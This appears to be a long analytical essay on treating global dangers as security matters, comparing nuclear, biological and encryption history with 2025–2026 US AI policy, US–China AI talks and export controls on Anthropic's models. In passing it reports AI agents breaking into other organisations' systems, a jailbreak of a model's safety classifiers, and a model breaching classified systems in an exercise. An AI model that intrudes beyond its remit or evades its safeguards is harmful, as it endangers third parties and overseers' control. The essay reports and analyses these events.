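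## Can a danger to all humanity be treated as a security matter without feeding rivalry between states?

The Security Council debated AIDS mainly as a danger to African states. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and perhaps advanced AI, however, could endanger people everywhere, so rival states ought to share an interest in controlling them. Yet macrosecuritisation, which usually aims to protect humanity as a whole, has failed more often than it has succeeded.

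### Why great powers rarely agree

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain these failures in a doctoral dissertation finished a few months before his death in March 2023. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears thought that two accounts of the danger compete within each great power. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival might get the technology first, so the nation has to stay ahead. Attempts to protect humanity fail when the second account prevails and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", according to the abstract reprinted on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

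Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. In each he looked at how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence and what they wanted, and what leaders believed about the threat. He also compared a longer list of cases, in which great powers had agreed on extraordinary action against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological weapons, but not on climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, or AI.

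In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, since the Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. There is also a risk of circularity, because leaders' priorities cannot explain their failure to agree if that failure is the main evidence that they put the nation first. Sears's third factor can avoid this problem, because archives can show what leaders believed before the talks ended.

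Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They think a call to save humanity challenges the whole system of sovereign states, so officials working within that system come to see the danger as something humanity can live with indefinitely. If they are right, even states that were not rivals would find it hard to agree. Both explanations can be applied to the talks of 1946.

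### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as his negotiator, presented an American plan to the United Nations. It drew on a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped write, which argued that inspectors alone could not stop a country from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous steps, from the mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

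Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that reversed the order.

| Question | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | International control of mines and plants | A ban on making or using atomic bombs |
| What happens to existing bombs? | The United States gives them up once controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
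| Who checks? | An international authority with its own staff | States pass their own laws, and talks on controls continue |
| Can a great power veto punishment? | No | Yes |

Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each government asked the other to take the risk first. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections, but it never accepted international ownership or gave up the veto.

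The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Each government's actions at the time support Sears. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and on 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. Baruch's speech contained both of Sears's accounts. He told delegates that they had to choose between life and death for the world, and that no country would surrender "winning weapons" in return for words alone. A plan without his terms on punishment might have been easier to defend, but Stalin would probably have refused any plan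 that left him without a bomb.

Britain's behaviour fits Uchaev and Kvartalnov better. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, although the United States was an ally. They wanted their own partly because the Atomic Energy Act had cut Britain off from American nuclear information and partly because they thought a great power ought to have one.

Soviet officials regarded the Baruch Plan as a way for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), a response to Sears's earlier work, raises a similar worry that security pursued in humanity's name could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". But a plan can serve both one state's interests and humanity's. The Baruch Plan would have favoured the United States for some years and might also have prevented the arms race.

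### Limiting who has the bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, and it owned no mines or plants. President Eisenhower had proposed it partly to share civilian nuclear technology. According to Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, he also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate and to shape the new world order. Röhrlich finds that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

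The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and recognised as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology.

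The checks, known as safeguards, work partly like an audit. Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they measure:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement error limits this method. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and visits. For a long time they mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. A stronger agreement followed in 1997, but it is voluntary.

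In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine are known or believed to have them now. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, attributes this partly to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it made seeking a bomb shameful. It also helped that bombs are expensive and difficult to make, and that Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

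The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War. This was much easier than agreeing on the Baruch Plan, since neither had to give up any bombs and both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, the five recognised powers still have their weapons. The other members are probably safer than they would be in a world with 25 nuclear powers, but they accepted permanent limits in return for a promise to pursue disarmament that had no deadline.

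### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks. His reasons mostly concerned the national interest. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders doubted that they could control a disease once released. Advisers also warned that poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would weaken the American advantage.

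The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The American and British governments thought inspection impractical, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. They also had less to lose if someone cheated, because they had already decided that the weapons were of little use to them.

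The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

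Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The American decision was unilateral and nobody could verify it, so it did little to reassure them. It still removed one of the world's two largest programmes and made the treaty possible. It is harder to say whether the world became safer, because the Soviet programme grew so large.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2023 leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risk from nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a way to limit the danger without a treaty or much trust. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

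Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the fears of a state whose rival is close to building such a system. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. The threatened state has a strong reason to interfere, first by spying, then by damaging the software or power supply, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. If each government knows this, none will try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think that it largely exists already. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities. They also want the great powers to keep the most dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits access to nuclear weapons.

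An advantage of the proposal is that even a selfish government could hold back. But it differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under the proposal, a state would have to strike first, at a research project it could not observe well, before the rival crossed a line that nobody has defined. A mistaken intelligence report could start a war. An attack might also delay the project by only a few months if the researchers had copied their work elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of a strike on data centres to keep the peace, but *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives such a strike as an example of what could go wrong if states treat AI as a matter of national security.

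In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to an earlier step in the argument for this strategy, the assumption that security agencies will take over advanced AI. He thinks that such predictions help to bring the takeover about, because companies and campaigners adapt to it before it happens. Some who make the prediction also stand to gain, including firms that sell to the armed forces. They may still be right, and Leicht accepts that an outside shock could bring the agencies in anyway. His evidence that Washington was still treating AI mostly as a commercial technology also dates from early 2025.

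### Racing without rules

Talk of rivalry can weaken safety rules inside a country as well as agreements between countries, as the Atomic Energy Commission's double role showed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument, now made about AI, that safety rules slow a country down, so it should drop them to stay ahead. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

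Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that the lead a country gains would last, that rules really slow companies down, and that the country would end up more secure. The argument depends on all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards might soon disappear while the danger remained. He also thinks that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models would give attackers tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

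The first point is Abiri's best, though countries whose models get similar test scores can still differ greatly in how many chips they have and how widely they can use their models. The second is less certain, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A badly designed AI rule could slow a company down without making anyone safer. But a supporter of the race has to show that a particular rule harms security more than it helps, and pointing to China isn't enough to show that.

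### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who analysed 25 American texts on AI, accept Sears's account of great-power rivalry but think national security can sometimes serve humanity too. A government worried about an attack on its own people might make AI companies limit what their models reveal about biological weapons, or make firms that sell DNA check orders more carefully. Either measure would also make people in other countries safer. Even a measure against a rival can have this effect. If the United States forces companies to protect their models from Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal.

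They add that national action may be the easier first step towards an agreement, and cite the American renunciation of biological weapons. But such a step can leave most of the danger in place, as the Soviet programme showed. National AI rules also have limited benefits. A buyer refused by an American DNA company may find a less careful supplier abroad. Better protection for a model does not help other countries if the main danger comes from the company or government that owns it.

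Whether a security measure feeds rivalry between states probably depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Rules against engineered diseases protect people of every nationality, but restrictions meant only to keep a rival behind give that rival a reason to develop the technology faster, and may make it less willing to discuss the dangers both countries face.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

American and Chinese leaders have discussed these dangers before. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, an agreement McNamara calls "nebulous", and officials met once in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

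The latest attempt grew out of trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes exchanges between the two negotiating teams a few days before Xi met President Trump in September. After that summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

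*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quotes a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the dialogue had begun, the two countries were setting up the warning channel, and he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the aim was to protect both states and prevent misunderstandings. Before leaving for China, he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

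Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and does not commit China to a rule for its armed forces.

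By late November, the dialogue had produced a statement of principle on military AI, broader than the 2024 one, and plans to set up a warning channel and share test methods. A warning channel could still be valuable. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, although neither gave up any weapons for it. The AI channel would also require little of either side, since each can warn the other without slowing its own work or admitting inspectors. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

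## How far has AI become a security matter, and how well do the older cases fit it?

For years, people in Washington called AI a matter of national survival, but little changed as a result. These claims were securitising moves that gained little acceptance. Four of the best-known claims also differ on what is in danger.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project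 to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

| Move | What is in danger | From what | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security commission, 2021 | The United States and its technological lead | China | More public money, faster military use, export controls |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Humanity | AI itself | Make the risk "a global priority" |
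| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The "free world" | China | A secret project run by the government |
| China commission, 2024 | American leadership | China | A Manhattan-style programme |

Only the extinction statement is about humanity as a whole, and it alone proposes no specific measure. The security commission's ideas had the clearest follow-up in government policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though rivalry with China might have led to that anyway. The government has not built the programme that the China commission wanted. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

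### New names and new offices

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. According to Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, British policy had been moving towards security since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which some officials called a "Sputnik moment". She found confusion about the aim. Some people wanted to guard against misuse of AI, while others wanted to defend computer systems against new threats.

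The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but national security was also his main reason for keeping the centre. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which include testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. CAISI later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

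In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), and by November some staff were reporting there informally.

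On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has until early February 2027, 120 days, to recommend what the government should do about AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes its remit as cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches.

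Clayton has used both kinds of language. He appealed to competition with rivals when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026)). Two weeks after his appointment, he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company whose AI breaks into a website is responsible for it, which a consumer protection agency could also have said (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). On Didier Bigo's account of security as routine work, though, Clayton's language matters less than the fact that an intelligence chief is now in charge of AI.

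The Justice Department has its own task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Most of this is reorganisation, which any government may do under ordinary rules. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September are voluntary, and the bills in Congress, including one to ban superintelligence, have not become law. An export order of June 2026 went further because it was legally binding. I would call AI partly securitised in the United States because security officials have taken over much of the subject but have so far used few extraordinary measures.

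Only a small audience accepted these changes. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having the most advanced models. The administration, by contrast, says it aims to keep the lead in AI.

### Counting words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how Americans talk about AI and security, using 25 texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", some taken from securitisation theory and some added after a first reading. The sharpest contrast was between the security commission's interim report of 2019 and President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

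| Share of all codes in the document | Commission, 2019 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Regulation comes up almost 13 times as often as militarization in the order. In the commission's report, militarization comes up about three times as often as regulation, and China is mentioned 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job shapes its language. They also considered whether party politics matters, because texts from Trump's first term tend to emphasise threats. However, an order he issued in 2020 did not fit that pattern, and they left the question open.

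The count partly measures what a document is about. Congress had asked the commission to study national security, so military terms were to be expected. A Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security scored far higher, with 43.7 percent for militarization, although the service explains issues to members of Congress and does not campaign for policies.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide along the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To see whether two terms *a* and *b* were linked by more than chance, they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

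score = ln[*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))] / −ln *p*(*a*,*b*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of windows that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, and took these as a sign of how each government puts its policy into practice.

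| | Closest to "safety" | Best-connected terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body (checks before a product goes on sale) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China use the same words to mean different things. Safety means a certified product in the EU, a reliable system in the US and social order in China. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so Chinese officials do not have to choose between the two, as the British and American institutes did.

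The American result is less solid than it looks. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, so the strongest American link seems to rest on a single sentence. The scores imply about 2,000 windows in all, 280 of them containing "safety", and the formula then gives

ln[(14 × 2,000) / (280 × 15)] / ln(2,000 / 14) ≈ 0.38

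By the same reasoning, the use of "health" about 65 times in the European texts is much better evidence. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

Neither study can show whether anyone with power accepted an argument or changed a rule because of it. Trump's order on the new name, for example, refers to "promise" and "limitless opportunities", so a search for threat words would probably class it as ordinary politics. Yet within days he had put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy. Guo and Zhang accept that official texts may differ from what officials do, and secret decisions would not appear in such texts.

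In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) described how security arguments were entering rules that had mostly concerned trade, competition and product safety. He thought the struggle over AI was undecided, and worried that officials would treat any doubtful use as a security matter. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI like other products. It exempts military and national security uses, and lets police use live facial recognition in some cases where others may not.

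The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that China's central government used security language to win support for its AI plans from local officials, companies and the public. The aim was to speed AI up, whereas American officials had classed encryption as a munition to slow its spread. Zeng also thought this language could damage China's own goals for AI.

### Was it inevitable?

In March 2025 Leicht had good reasons to doubt that security agencies would soon take over AI. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. Trump talked almost entirely about civilian uses when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

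Leicht expected commercial and political obstacles to slow any change. The atomic bomb might never have existed without government money, but private investors were already paying for AI and competition was producing rapid progress. Technology executives close to Trump wanted the government to spend less and stay out of their way.

Much of this held. By November 2026 the US government had not nationalised an AI company, and CAISSI's budget was far smaller than a crash programme's. But the obstacles did not stop security officials from getting involved. Leicht had joked about people hurrying to rename "the safety institute" to suit the new mood, and the government renamed it three months later.

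He had allowed that a shock might bring the agencies in, and something like one came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into the websites and computer systems of other organisations. In a milder case, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. American companies had failed to control their own products, which is closer to the laboratory accidents of 2014 than to the anthrax letters, but the government still gave the problem to its intelligence chief.

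Leicht also warned that securitisation cannot be undone, because the people who benefit from secrets, defence contracts and Pentagon budgets want to keep them. The encryption rules are a partial counterexample, since the government gave up most of them in 2000. But that took about two decades, and the companies that opposed the rules had no large defence contracts to lose. His other warning was that officials can dismiss outside experts by claiming to know what secret systems can do. This is easier to believe now that CAISSI has stopped publishing.

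### How AI differs from the older technologies

Most historical comparisons for AI are with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics say the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that it can still supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss, as the Baruch Plan does.

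She is right that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI can be useful. But she included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations, so her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. Making bold proposals easier to discuss can also do harm as well as good, since the comparison with the Manhattan Project did this for the China commission's proposal.

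Vermeer compared AI with four technologies (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) and concluded that none is a perfect match. The table compares AI with the three that governments treated most clearly as security matters, using some of his criteria and some of Hatz's.

| | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
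| Who had it when controls began? | The US government | Governments, then universities and firms | Public and private laboratories | Private companies |
| How hard is it to copy? | Very hard without uranium or plutonium | Easy | Microbes multiply, but need skilled handling | Easy once trained, expensive to train |
| How wide is its civilian use? | Mainly power and medicine | Most digital communication | Medical research | Almost any work with information |
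| Is there an agreed measure of danger? | Yes, such as kilograms of plutonium or radiation dose | Only of strength, in bits | Partly, through lists and laboratory safety levels | No |

Private companies own the most advanced AI, whereas in 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear plants and the uranium. CAISSI can test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because companies agree to it, and developers often give it versions with some safeguards removed. Public Health Service doctors got into private uranium mines by agreeing not to alarm the miners, which is an uncomfortable precedent. No such bargain over AI is known, but critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry. Mügge adds that governments can eventually catch up with what companies know about most technologies, but AI changes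 so fast that the companies stay ahead and can exaggerate a security danger to sell unnecessary products or rules.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A thief can copy it without taking the original, and nobody can recall it once it is public. Encryption is the better precedent for this, because export controls did not keep the encryption program PGP inside the United States. Vermeer warns against any policy that depends mainly on stopping software or weights from spreading.

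Training advanced AI takes large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, so several of the works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. But chips are harder to detect than those materials because they give off no radiation, and the theft of a trained model could undo much of the benefit of controlling them. In one of those works, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, and he expects ideas about advanced AI to leak even under equally strict security.

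Restrictions on AI have greater drawbacks because civilians use it so widely. Nuclear technology has had the same two main uses for decades, as Mügge notes, and most people never handle it. A limit on a frontier model could affect programmers, translators and doctors as well as anyone trying to design a weapon. Encryption is again the closest precedent, since export controls also weakened the protection of Americans' banking and email. Vermeer's main lesson is that governments should avoid setting national security against economic strength.

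A narrower approach would follow the select agent rules, which cover only a list of microbes rather than biology as a whole. A rule for AI could similarly cover only help with weapons or computer break-ins. It would be harder to apply, because a laboratory can lock plague in a separate freezer, while the same AI model may be able both to explain a vaccine and to help someone make a pathogen.

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Inspectors can compare the amount of missing plutonium with the amount needed for a bomb. Tests of an AI model can show that it can break into a computer, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way or how much harm would follow. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of AI catastrophes were less detailed than those of nuclear war, and several writers in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to convince everyone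 of the danger at once. The incidents of 2026 made some dangers more concrete but did not establish how large they are.

Of the older cases, the argument over altered bird flu viruses is the closest match to AI, because experts' estimates of the risk from a single laboratory differed by a factor of millions. The match is imperfect, since biologists could agree on which microbes to list.

Vermeer's advice depends on how dangerous AI is and what it takes to develop. If AI is gravely dangerous and needs scarce hardware, he thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could suit it. If the danger is small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the approach taken with genetic engineering, where researchers and public bodies agreed on common rules. Governments are choosing among these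 approaches before anyone has settled which description is true, and officials with access to classified tests are best placed to argue for their own description.

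## Has security treatment made AI safer so far?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented. The controls lasted 18 days, and there is enough public information about them to ask whether they made anyone safer.

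### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which helps both people who repair computer systems and people who break into them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that look for dangerous requests and block them.

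Some security officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the Mythos model released in April. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including, reportedly, a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

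On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived soon after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

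The government and Anthropic disagree about much of this. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser, whose version appears in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it has an obvious interest in making the order look unnecessary.

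| | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the problem? | It could give somebody a working cyber weapon | Other public models could do the same things |
| Did officials ask for a fix first? | Yes, and Anthropic's chief executive refused | A person close to the company says the demand came without warning |
| What was the order based on? | The government's own assessment of the risk | Spoken evidence of one narrow way round the safeguards |

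Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, was responsible for assessing models. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not done a joint review, because the rules did not require one for this kind of letter. No assessment behind the order has become public.

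Some of the most alarming claims are unverified. According to The Economist, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that, during an exercise, Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An online commentary, *The Once and Future Fable 4*, attributes that account to a series of misunderstandings, though it accepts that Mythos helped the testers a lot. The Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to a model. Outsiders cannot check either story, so neither is much help in judging whether the order was justified.

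### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick's order relied partly on the idea of a deemed export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in Boston gives secret blueprints to a visiting French engineer, it has in effect exported them to France.

Using an AI model probably does not work the same way. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone was not a release. The bureau also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to all foreigners.

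The government's best reply is that people can partly copy a model without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, they ask it a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed export rule exempts finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from it.

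Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position more plausible. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something such as a hacking tool. But this argument would support a rule about dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

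The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, had sued the government on 23 June. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government therefore kept a power that no court had examined.

### What improved

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

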